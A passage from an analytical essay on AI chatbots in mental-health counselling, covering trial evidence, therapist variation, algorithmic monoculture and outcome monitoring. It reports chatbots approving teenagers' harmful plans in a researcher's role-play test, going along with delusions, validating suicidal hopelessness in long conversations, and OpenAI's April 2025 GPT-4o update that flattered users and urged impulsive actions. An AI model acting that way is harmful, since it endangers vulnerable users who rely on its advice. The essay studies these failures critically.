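Many differences between the trials could explain why their results vary. Some trials in the review compared a chatbot with nothing, and others with self-help books, psychoeducation or routine care. Some recruited patients from clinics, including people with mainly physical illnesses, and others recruited students or the general public. Some gave users human guidance. The trials of Therabot, Kai and Rosie differ in all these ways. Rosie's lack of effect could be due to the chatbot, its healthy users, the active comparator or the longer follow-up, and no statistical method can separate these possible causes with only one trial of each chatbot.

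Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, similarly criticise earlier reviews for often mixing age groups, types of chatbot and comparators. This mixing helps explain why the averages disagree. The review of reviews cites a meta-analysis of AI-driven chatbots that found an effect of 0.61 on depression, about twice the effect Zhang and colleagues found for generative chatbots.

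Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, reported on a newer meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials that found an even lower average benefit for depression of 0.21, or a little over one point on the PHQ-9. A stricter method widened the confidence interval to include zero. The benefit for anxiety was 0.14 and not statistically significant. Fourteen trials had a high risk of bias, only two had a low risk, and few followed people for more than three months. Generative chatbots did not achieve a better alliance than the other conversational programs in the trials.

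Yesil concludes that releasing chatbots without human support is an "unvalidated clinical gamble". That is a reasonable warning about untested products, but a small average effect does not mean that every chatbot has a small effect. If half of the chatbots produced an effect of 0.4 and the others did nothing, the average would be 0.2. A health service would do well to choose an effective one, but it would not know from the average alone that the chatbots differed.

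Pooling more trials of this kind will not show which chatbots are better. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether chatbots work at all, so they excluded trials in which the comparison group also used a chatbot. But those are the trials that change the counsellor while keeping clients and conditions the same. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) used this design, randomly assigning 185 adults to a purpose-built therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessment alone.

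A trial like that, with about 60 people in each group, can detect only large differences. Suppose two chatbots differ as much as an average therapist and one who is a standard deviation better, a gap of 0.22. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, researchers would need about 310 users per chatbot, nearly as many as Shoshani and colleagues assigned to Kai.

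## Clients whom one counsellor serves badly

A trial large enough to rank two chatbots would still compare only their average results, and the chatbot with the better average might do worse with some users. Similarly, a human therapist may be excellent at treating panic attacks but poor at treating heavy drinking. Such differences in how well the same therapist does with different clients, problems or methods are called within-therapist variation. Everyone who uses the same version of a model has a counsellor with the same weak spots.

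### Strong and weak areas

In *Therapist effectiveness* (2011), Kraus, Castonguay and colleagues analysed outcomes for 6,960 patients of 696 therapists in several areas of symptoms and everyday functioning. They called a therapist effective in an area if the therapist's average patient reliably improved in it, and harmful if the average patient reliably got worse. Depending on the area, between 33% and 65% of therapists were harmful, ineffective or impossible to classify. A therapist's results in one area poorly predicted their results in another.

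With only ten patients per therapist, luck must have affected many of these classifications. It could also have weakened the correlations between areas, making therapists look more specialised than they are. In a later study described by the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, therapists who were particularly good at treating depression in one set of 30 patients were still above average at it in their next 30. Their results were fairly stable, but therapists who are good at everything would produce the same pattern.

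Nissen-Lie, Goldberg and colleagues (2016), in *Are therapists uniformly effective across patient outcome domains?*, came to the opposite conclusion. In data from 5,828 American and 616 Swedish clients, they found that therapists who got good results on one part of a questionnaire also tended to get good results on the others. The two findings may be compatible. Nissen-Lie and colleagues compared heavily overlapping parts of general distress questionnaires, while Kraus's questionnaire has separate scales for problems as different as sleep, substance misuse and violence. A therapist who can relieve low mood will probably relieve general distress as well, but may not know how to treat an addiction.

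The Ohio trial of matching clients to therapists gives better evidence of specialisation, because the same therapists saw both matched and unmatched clients. Its effect sizes therefore compare each therapist's results with matched clients to that therapist's results with unmatched clients, as Coyne, Constantino and colleagues (2024) point out in *Therapist-Level Moderators of Patient-Therapist Match Effectiveness in Community Psychotherapy*. Before the trial, the average therapist had been notably effective in 1.6 of 12 problem areas and ineffective in about one.

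The benefit of matching was largest (an effect size of 1.25) for clients whose therapist was effective with all three of their worst problems. It was still 0.75 for clients whose therapist had no strength in those problems and no weakness in any of the 12 areas. More than half of the matched clients were in the second group, which suggests that much of the benefit came from avoiding therapists with a serious weakness. If the same is true of AI models, a developer may help users more by fixing a version's worst areas than by improving its best ones.

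Therapists seldom know their own weak areas. Coyne and colleagues note that therapists tend to overestimate how well they do with particular problems, and that clients often choose from directories in which therapists simply tick the problems they treat.

A therapist's results can also depend on the type of therapy. *Are Some Therapists More Effective When They Deliver One Type of Therapy* combines data from five trials in which 30 therapists treated depressed clients with both CBT and psychodynamic therapy. Across all the therapists, the two treatments differed by 0.08 standard deviations, which was not distinguishable from zero. The estimated difference for individual therapists ranged from 0.65 in favour of CBT to 0.35 in favour of psychodynamic therapy, and it was at least 0.2 for 14 of the 30.

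These estimates are rough because some therapists may have treated as few as two clients with one of the methods, and about 30% of clients had no final depression score. Still, a developer should not assume that two methods will work equally well for its model just because they do for the average therapist.

### Gaps that cancel out across therapists

Therapists also differ in how well they do with different groups of clients. Hayes, McAleavey and colleagues (2016), in *Psychotherapists’ Outcomes With White and Racial/Ethnic Minority Clients*, studied 3,825 clients of 251 therapists at American college counselling centres. After adjustment for initial distress, White and racial or ethnic minority clients had almost identical results on average, but some therapists did better with White clients and others with minority clients. The gap between the two groups had a standard deviation of 0.100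 points across therapists, compared with a standard deviation of 0.586 points for results among clients of the same therapist.

Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.17 standard deviations. If one counsellor from this pool saw every client, a gap of about that size would be typical, in either direction. If the gap favoured White clients and 50% of them passed some threshold for recovery, only 43% of equally distressed minority clients would pass it. Across 10,000 therapists with equal caseloads, the random gaps would largely cancel out, and the typical gap for the population would be about 0.002 standard deviations.

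The size of the gap is uncertain, because half of the therapists had four or fewer minority clients. The 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.06 to 0.30 in the same units. Hayes and colleagues also tested whether therapist characteristics, including ethnicity, sex, training and experience, predicted a therapist's gap, and found none that did.

Other studies show a similar pattern. In a study of community clinics by Larrison and colleagues, described by Hayes and colleagues, 24 therapists had better results with Black clients, 12 with White clients, and 26 did about equally well with both. These counts are unreliable because the typical therapist had only two Black clients. Drinane, Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *The Myth of the Safe Space*, studied 1,725 clients of 50 therapists at a university counselling centre. Sexual orientation made no difference to outcomes on average,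 but the difference in improvement between orientations varied from therapist to therapist, just as Saxon and Barkham's therapists varied in how well they did with severe problems.

### A good average with a group that gets worse

Suppose that a million people use one version of a model. For 95% of them, depression falls by an average of 6 points on the PHQ-9. The other 5% get worse by an average of 4 points, perhaps because the model encourages a habit that is harmful for people with their condition. The average improvement is:

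0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 4 = 5.5 points

If the model had helped the 5% as much as everyone else, the average would have been 6 points. Its failure with 50,000 people lowers the average by only half a point.

The table compares this version with one that works equally well for everyone. Changes within each group are assumed to follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5.9 points, the figure for clients of the same therapist in the NHS service that Saxon and colleagues studied.

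| | Works equally well for everyone | Fails 5% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Average improvement, all users | 6.0 points | 5.5 points |
| Average change in the 5% group | 6.0 points better | 4.0 points worse |
| Users whose score rises by 6 points or more | 2.1% | 3.8% |

A trial with 200 users would include about ten people from the group. The 95% interval for average improvement would extend nearly a point on either side, so nobody would notice the missing half-point. Researchers comparing the two versions would need about 2,300 users of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in averages. If they already knew which group to examine, they would need fewer than ten of its members on each version.

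If the model serves 5% of users badly, counting the users who reliably deteriorate detects the problem better than averaging everyone's outcomes, because the count nearly doubles. But more than half of the users who deteriorate would still come from the other 95%, so the count would not show which group the model serves badly.

Thousands of human therapists could fail just as many people if each did badly with a different 5% of the population. About 50,000 of the million clients would still get a therapist who made them worse, and the average improvement would still be 5.5 points. But if those 50,000 switched to another therapist at random, only about 2,500 would again get one who made them worse, whereas with a single model all 50,000 would still have the wrong counsellor.

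### Weaknesses found in tests of models

Researchers have found several weaknesses in AI models that could lead them to serve particular groups badly. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and four of Meta's Llama models in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. They gave each model 72 short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary daily troubles, then asked questions from a survey of public attitudes, such as whether the model would be willing to work closely with the person.

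In a survey of five models by Moore and colleagues, GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%. None of the models gave stigmatising answers about people with ordinary troubles. Four showed more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression. But the survey included a question that counsellors aren't asked, about whether a person should marry into the family, and the researchers acknowledge that survey answers may not predict how a model behaves.

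Their second experiment was closer to counselling. They wrote ten messages, two for each of five symptoms, and judged whether the models' replies were appropriate. GPT-4o and the newer Llama models passed less than 80% of the time, while 16 human therapists passed 93% of the time. The models' results varied widely by symptom. They almost always replied appropriately to signs of mania, and did so about 80% of the time for suicidal thoughts. For delusions, GPT-4o and the largest Llama model replied appropriately only about 45% of the time. When a user claimed to be dead, every model invited the user to say more, but none said that the user was alive.

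With two messages per symptom, one message can account for much of a score. These models are also old, and newer ones may handle the same messages well. However, a test by the makers of Ash suggests that ChatGPT 5.2 still had the problem.

Another weakness is giving advice before learning enough about the client. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues presented the same two scripted clients to 17 licensed therapists and to chatbots available in May 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

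| Average across the two scenarios | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Words written | 393 | 1,415 |
| Requests for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Reassurances | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The chatbots made more suggestions in total because they wrote much more. Per 100 words, they made about 0.5 suggestions, compared with 0.8 for the therapists. The difference in questions matters more. The chatbots asked for detail 0.2 times per 100 words, and the therapists 1.7 times. The scripted clients sent the same next message whatever reply they got, so the study cannot show whether the extra questions would have been useful. But quick advice is most likely to go wrong for people who leave out something important, such as how much they drink.

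Scholich and colleagues also describe a study of models delivering CBT. The models were good at spotting unhelpful thoughts but less good at helping people change them, so a model's skills can be uneven even within one method.

*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, by Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (August 2026), found the same tendency to advise too soon in newer models. The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek V3.2 in conversations with another language model, which played seven people who had just learned that a close relative had dementia. All four models talked more than they listened and began solving problems before they had explored the situation. They did not differ detectably in how well they calmed the person down.

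Fonseca and colleagues argue that this is a poor fit for a crisis, because people under acute stress can take in very little new information. Language models also judged the conversations, so real carers might have reacted differently.

For *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers and asked ten chatbots to approve six harmful plans. The chatbots included ChatGPT, Gemini, the companion apps Replika and Nomi, and several apps sold as therapy. Clark reports 19 approvals in 60 attempts, though the article's counts by chatbot and by plan both add up to 20. The number of approvals depended heavily on the plan.

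| Teenager's plan | Chatbots that approved, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Stay in the bedroom for a month without human contact | 9 |
| Drop out of school during a manic episode | 4 |
| "Cross over" to join AI friends in eternity | 3 |
| Date a 24-year-old teacher | 3 |
| Take a knife to school | 1 |
| Try cocaine | 0 |

ChatGPT and Gemini each approved one plan, and Nomi approved five. The chatbots firmly opposed obvious dangers such as cocaine, but nearly all of them praised a depressed girl's decision to isolate herself, which can sound like self-care. Clark had told them that she had stopped her medication and cut off her friends and family. Clark also praised the chatbots for being supportive and pressed them to take a position, as a real teenager might. Clark tested each chatbot only once on each scenario, so a second attempt might have gone differently.

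All of these studies judged replies and did not follow real users to see who got better. Scholich and colleagues cite research by Sharma and colleagues suggesting that a mental health tool built on a language model may help some groups more than others.

### Do human therapists have the same blind spots?

Human weaknesses cancel out only if they differ from therapist to therapist, and some are shared. In the area where the therapists studied by Kraus and colleagues did worst, 65% were harmful, ineffective or unclassifiable. Two therapists chosen at random would both be in that group 42% of the time, so switching would help much less than in the example with random blind spots. Moore and colleagues also cite evidence that racial bias has led clinicians to over-diagnose certain groups, and a client cannot easily escape a bias that most clinicians have.

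In the tests that included human therapists, though, the therapists had the models' weaknesses to a lesser degree. They replied appropriately more often to the messages about delusions and other symptoms, and they asked more questions. Clark tested no therapists and assumed that any competent one would have opposed all six plans. That assumption seems safe for the plans involving cocaine and the teacher, but it would be useful to know how many therapists would have accepted the plan to spend a month in the bedroom if the client had pressed them.

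If human therapists and AI models fail different clients, a population that uses both has some protection. A client whom the model serves badly could do well with a therapist, if somebody notices the problem and a therapist is available.

### Can a model adapt to each user?

A single model might still avoid serving any group of clients badly if it adapted well enough to each person. It responds to what each user writes, so it could be gentle with one and firm with another.

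To treat clients differently, the model would first have to recognise who needs different treatment. Fonseca and colleagues tested part of this ability by having four models read conversations in which GPT-4.1 played a person seeking help, then rate that person's personality. The models' average ratings correlated at 0.78 with the personality GPT-4.1 had been told to portray. The correlation was still 0.41 when GPT-4.1 had no personality instructions, so the models were partly inferring personality from details such as age and circumstances. They placed a trait in the correct band (low, medium or high) 63% of the time with the instructions and 53% without.

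A single model's ratings were reliable for broad personality traits (0.87, where 1 is perfect) but much less so for reactance (0.49), which is how strongly someone resists being told what to do. Reactance is among the things a counsellor most needs to know before giving advice. Real people may also be harder to read than a language model playing a character.

Besides a user's personality, the model may need to know about their diagnosis, medication, drinking, past suicide attempts and living situation. Human therapists can ask about these at an assessment, but a general assistant starts with whatever the user types. If it gives advice before asking questions, it may never find out that the user belongs to a group it serves badly.

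A model can serve a client badly even when it has the relevant information. Clark told the chatbots that the boy with mania had hardly slept for weeks, had stopped his medication and had been in hospital twice. Four of them still supported his plan to leave school and follow God's command to start a street mission. Moore and colleagues gave their models instructions based on clinical guidelines, including not to go along with delusions. The instructions improved the replies a great deal, but the models still failed more than half of the time on delusions. If a model is biased against people with schizophrenia, a user who mentions the diagnosis may even get a worse reply than one who doesn't.

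The model would also need data on what helps people like this user, which one person's chats cannot provide. In the Ohio trial, the researchers needed outcomes from at least 15 earlier clients to identify a therapist's strengths and weaknesses. A developer could collect outcomes from thousands of users with each kind of problem and learn far more about its model's weak areas than most therapists know about their own. Without those outcomes, the model can adapt only to how users react during the conversation, and the girl who wanted to stay in her room would have reacted best to a chatbot that agreed with her.

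## How one weakness reaches everyone at once

When millions of people use the same AI model or similar ones, one weakness can cause a shared failure, which affects many of them at once. Researchers have studied shared failures mainly in hiring and lending, where they use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone has planted the same crop.

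### From hiring to counselling

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a sudden disaster. They imagine two firms hiring one person each from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or a shared algorithm that ranks candidates more accurately. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the candidate the algorithm ranked second, so one mistaken ranking affects both hires, whereas a separate recruiter would have judged the candidates afresh.

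Their proof needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that chooses second must also do better when the first firm's ranking was less accurate. Under these conditions, there is always some level of accuracy for the algorithm at which each firm gains by using it, whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if they kept their recruiters.

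This result depends on competition for candidates, so it does not carry over to counselling. Helping one client does not make the model's conversation with the next one worse, so a model that is better than the available therapists for each client is also better for all clients together. Even in hiring the damage may be limited, since *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves an upper limit on the loss in one kind of market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk there. But the value of a fresh judgement does carry over to counselling, because a client whom one counsellor has failed may want to try another.

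Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied people whom every system fails, such as an applicant whom every employer's software rejects. They measure how far the failures overlap:

Overlap = share of people whom every system fails ÷ product of the systems' failure rates

A value of 1 means that the systems fail the same people no more often than chance would predict. In experiments with census and credit data, classifiers trained on the same records generally had more overlap in whom they failed than classifiers trained on separate records from the same source. The two groups had nearly identical error rates, so testing each classifier alone would not have revealed the difference.

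The researchers also expected more overlap when developers adapted one large pretrained model for several tasks, but the results were mixed. Image classifiers trained from scratch overlapped more than those adapted from a shared model. Two counselling apps built on the same model may therefore fail different people, depending on how their developers adapted it.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the worry that more people will be excluded from work if firms share a hiring algorithm. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. They accept that a shared algorithm would exclude more people if every firm hired anyone above a fixed score, but object that this assumes more jobs exist when firms use different algorithms.

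That objection is good for hiring but poor for counselling, because one client's recovery does not prevent another's. If different counsellors fail different people, more clients can eventually find one who helps. The exclusion argument is therefore stronger in counselling than in the field for which researchers developed it, although it matters only for clients who try more than one counsellor.

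### Weaknesses present at release

Some weaknesses come from how developers train a model. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) classified advice by whether it comforts or challenges people and whether it respects their judgement and the facts. They then followed Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, through its stages of training. Constructive reassurance made up 27% of its replies after pretraining, 70% after training on example answers and 74% in the finished model.

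The finished model could challenge people constructively but rarely did. The researchers gave it six attempts at each situation. When a human adviser had challenged the person, the model's six replies included at least one constructive challenge only 8% of the time. When the adviser had been supportive, the model matched that approach 97% of the time. Someone who needs to hear an objection would gain little from asking this model again.

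### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update can also introduce a weakness overnight into a model that people already use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model excessively agreeable. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

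The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting excessive agreement. It also believes the ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

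Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests of behaviour, where the results generally looked good, and safety tests on high-stakes topics such as suicide. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured excessive agreement. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

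The user trial was badly suited to finding this flaw because it relied on ratings, preferences and usage, and excessive agreement can improve all three. OpenAI had also used ratings to train the model, so a habit those ratings had encouraged was likely to be rated well in the trial.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who used ChatGPT every day that week could have used the old version, the update, and the update with new instructions, all under the same name. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

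OpenAI quickly withdrew the flawed version of GPT‑4o, within five days, but its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) cites published estimates that 2% to 24% of people use chatbots for companionship, emotional support or personal advice. Even 2% of 500 million would be ten million people a week. OpenAI does not estimate how many people were harmed, and it is reporting on its own conduct, though it openly admits overruling its testers' doubts.

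The flaw was also unusually easy to notice, because flattery appears in ordinary conversations about any subject. An update that gave slightly worse advice to people with eating disorders could remain in use much longer.

### Failures that build up over long conversations

Some weaknesses appear only after many messages. In the psychiatric condition folie à deux, two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Dohnány and colleagues propose that something similar can happen between a user and a chatbot. The user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot goes along with it. The user becomes more certain and says so, and the chatbot bases its next reply on a conversation that now contains more suspicion than before.

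To test the idea, they simulated 300 conversations about a worrying event at work, with copies of GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. Over ten turns, each side's paranoia increased the other's. But no real users took part, and the researchers had told the chatbot to adopt one of six characters, some of which reinforced paranoia. The simulation therefore shows that such a loop is possible, but it doesn't measure how common it is.

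*TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) compared three open mental health chatbots in short and long tests. When simulated users asked directly about suicide, the chatbots gave suitable crisis resources 85% to 92% of the time. All three failed in longer conversations where the user only hinted at suicidal thoughts. In one example, the user started by feeling down and by the twelfth message saw no point in continuing. The chatbot called the user's exhaustion "valid". Each sympathetic reply might have seemed reasonable on its own, but the chatbot never offered another way of looking at the problem or a way to cope.

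A search program steered the conversations towards failure, so the 67 failures it found don't show how often the chatbots fail. The chatbots were also small by current standards. But all six models tested, including three added later, missed indirect signs of a crisis, and five kept validating hopelessness.

The model has the same weakness with every user, but users encounter it after different numbers of messages, so each case can look like an isolated incident.

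### The value of a second opinion

Suppose that each of two counsellors fails a proportion p of clients, and that ρ is the correlation between their failures. The probability that both fail the same client is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

The first term is the probability that both counsellors fail a client if their failures are independent. The second is the covariance, which raises that probability when they tend to fail the same clients. If each counsellor fails 40% of clients and the correlation is 0.2, both fail 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.208 of them, or about 21%. The correlations in the table are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for counselling.

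| Correlation between failures | Clients whom both counsellors fail | Clients failed by the first whom the second helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 21% | 48% |
| 0.8 | 35% | 12% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% |

Among a million clients, raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.8 would add 144,000 people whom both counsellors fail, even though neither counsellor gets worse. By Bommasani and colleagues' measure, shared failures would rise from 1.3 to 2.2 times the number expected if the counsellors failed independently. For someone who starts a new chat with the same version, the correlation is probably close to the values near the bottom of the table.

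Human therapists probably don't fail independently either, because some problems are hard for anyone to treat. HCPLive's *Switching Therapists for Psychotherapy Offers No Advantage in MDD* (2026) reports a Dutch trial by Miggiels and colleagues with 163 depressed clients who had not responded to 16 sessions of therapy. The researchers randomly assigned them to keep the same therapist, change therapist, or change both therapist and type of therapy. After up to 16 more sessions, depression had fallen modestly overall, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers had expected a moderate benefit from changing therapist, according to the trial plan published by Dimence Groep.

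The Dutch trial may have found no improvement because the therapist effect is small. With an ICC of 5%, the therapists of the 40% of clients with the worst outcomes are on average only about 0.05 outcome standard deviations worse than therapists taken at random. Moving all these clients to average therapists would therefore improve their results by only about that much. A trial would need more than 6,000 clients per group to detect this reliably, and the Dutch trial had about 54 per group.

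This calculation leaves out how well each therapist suits each client. A second opinion could make a large difference to someone whose therapist is particularly bad at treating their problem. Monoculture therefore removes a modest protection for the typical client, but an important one for people whose problems the version treats badly.

Changing therapist may also make patients more likely to drop out. In *Impact of therapist change after initial contact and traumatic burden on dropout*, 40.4% of inpatients with borderline pathology (marked by unstable emotions and relationships) dropped out if their therapist changed, compared with 7.1% of those who kept the same therapist. The researchers did not assign the changes at random, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the gap.

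In the focus groups described in *An Integrative Engagement Model of Digital Psychotherapy*, some clients of online services who changed therapists were glad to have found a better one, while others were demoralised by having to repeat what they had already covered. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy says research on such transfers is scarce. Chatbot users can switch models more easily, but a second opinion is useful only if the next model has different weaknesses.

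### Do competing models restore variety?

The best evidence on whether models make the same mistakes comes from research outside counselling. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

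These percentages show how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They don't measure how often both are wrong, so they are not the correlation in the second-opinion formula. The comparison with random guessing also exaggerates how similar the models are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people might choose them too.

Models agreed in their errors more often when they came from the same company or were more accurate, and accuracy had the larger effect. On the first set of questions, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy added more than 5.

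*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated financial markets. Two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company, so using models from more companies did not remove the main source of the problem.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When the firms picked their models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the decisions had been independent, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have got none. In a beta-binomial model, a standard statistical model for such decisions, excluding a fifth of applicants takes a correlation of roughly 0.3 between firms' decisions. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, and rating CVs is very different from counselling. Still, the result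 suggests that switching between models gives some protection, though less than switching between independent judges.

Two AI models can share more of their errors than two human counsellors do and still leave fewer people without help, if each model fails less often. If two models each fail 20% of clients and their failures have a correlation of 0.8, 17% of clients are failed by both. If two counsellors each fail 40% with a correlation of 0.2, the figure is 21%.

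Studies of advice and emotional support find that competing models take similar approaches. Kumar and colleagues gave 1,280 personal problems from Reddit to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since succeeded by newer models. Depending on the model, 91.3% to 99.8% of replies were constructive reassurance, compared with 46.2% of human replies. Another AI model classified the replies. Using a different classifier changed the size of the gap, but the models still offered constructive reassurance more often than people did.

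Other researchers describe the same habits in more detail. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) found that six models from three families followed one template. *HEART* (2026) found that models relied mainly on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement, while people used a wider range of strategies. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared four models with the top-rated human replies to 11,565 posts, and found that the models tended to recommend communication and working through problems where the human advisers recommended leaving.

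Making a model's advice more varied can also make it worse. When Kumar and colleagues trained Olmo to imitate the human replies, its advice became as varied as theirs, but its support often became indulgent and its challenges cynical. In a blinded study, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked each imitation above the original model only about a quarter of the time, even when judging which reply would help more in the long term.

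Some claims about similarity also go too far. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues reported that 25 models, asked for a metaphor involving time, produced just two main ideas, a river and a weaver, a convergence they called an "Artificial Hivemind". *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the replies, but the replies also included dozens of less common comparisons, and time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

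Jiang and colleagues had also compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas still passed the original threshold for similarity because they answered the same prompt. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. Changing the prompt made the answers more varied, which suggests users and app makers can get some variety without a new model.

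None of these studies measured whether different models fail the same clients. We can't infer this from how similar their replies sound, because replies that sound alike can help different people, and replies that sound different can both miss a hint that the client is suicidal. Until researchers measure this directly, a person who tries a second company's model should expect a partly independent opinion at best.

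### Shared errors in human professions, and central repairs

Human therapists share errors too, through training and professional fashion. In the 1980s and 1990s, some used hypnosis and guided imagery to recover supposed memories of childhood abuse, and some of those memories were false. One of the clinicians who reviewed transcripts for Chandra and colleagues said that poorly trained peer counsellors also focus on validation and miss signs of a growing crisis.

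People rarely all make the same error to the same degree. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of American employers in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant could still find fairer firms. Therapists likewise adopt a fashion at different times, and some never do.

People who use the same chatbot may not come to think alike. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people who had discussed a dilemma with a chatbot borrowed some of its language when they wrote advice, but users of the same company's model did not detectably converge.

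The strongest argument for a single model is that its developer can correct it for everyone at once. Hedden and Raghavan point out that monoculture may make discrimination easier to find and remove, because the outcomes come directly from one algorithm. After OpenAI decided to restore the earlier GPT-4o, every user had it back within about a day.

A developer could also combine several models into one service. Hedden and Raghavan think this could match or beat separate algorithms if it proves practical. One model might draft a reply and another check it. But Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because they marked a wrong answer as correct when they would have made the same mistake. A checking model with the same weakness as the counselling model would therefore approve the bad reply.

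The developer can correct the model for all users at once, but only after someone has noticed the problem, and the correction cannot undo what users have already done. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) describes a large randomised trial in which up to 79% of participants followed a language model's advice after one 20-minute session, even on serious decisions that were hard to reverse. If users follow bad advice as readily, many will act on it before the developer can withdraw the version that gave it.

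## What outcome monitoring has achieved in human therapy

A developer can correct a model only after someone notices that it is failing people. Human therapists also have to notice when they are failing individual clients, and most do this badly. *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (Hannan, Lambert and colleagues, 2005) compared therapists' predictions with those of a statistical method. For three weeks, 20 trainees and 20 experienced therapists said after every session whether they expected the client to finish therapy worse off than at the start. They knew which questionnaire would be used to measure this and that about 8% of clients usually deteriorated.

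Lambert (2015) reports in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* that 40 of the 550 clients deteriorated. The therapists predicted deterioration for three clients and were right about one. A trainee made the correct prediction, so the experienced therapists foresaw none of the cases. The statistical method, which used only clients' questionnaire scores, identified 36 of the 40 according to Lambert and all 40 according to the original paper.

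Therapists also miss deterioration that has already happened. In *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010) read therapists' notes from 70 sessions at a university counselling centre where the client's score had become reliably worse since the first session. Only 15 notes (21%) recorded that the client had deteriorated, and 41 didn't mention progress at all. They also looked at 41 sessions where the score had worsened by at least 30 points since the previous one, more than twice the minimum for a reliable change. Only 32% of those notes mentioned it. Some therapists may have noticed and not written it down, but probably not most of them.

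Lambert suggests several reasons, including that clients hide negative reactions during sessions and that therapists seldom learn how their results compare with those of other therapists. In one survey, 90% of therapists put themselves in the top quarter of their profession, and none thought they were below average.

### From questionnaire to change of plan

Routine outcome monitoring gives therapists their clients' scores while there is still time to act on them. In Lambert's system, clients fill in the OQ-45, the 180-point distress questionnaire, before each session, which takes about five minutes. The average score is 45 in the general community and 81 among clients of outpatient clinics. Scores of 64 or more are in the clinical range, and a change counts as reliable if it is at least 14 points.

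Software then compares the score with the expected course for clients who started at a similar level. In *Presidential address*, Lambert describes how researchers worked out the expected course by dividing 11,492 clients into 50 bands by their first score, with at least 220 clients in each, and modelling how each band changed. Clients improved fastest at first and then more slowly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of sessions.

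The therapist sees a green signal if the client is progressing about as expected. A yellow signal means the client's score is among the worst 15% for clients with the same starting level at that session, and a red signal means it is among the worst 10%. Clients with a yellow or red signal are called "not on track".

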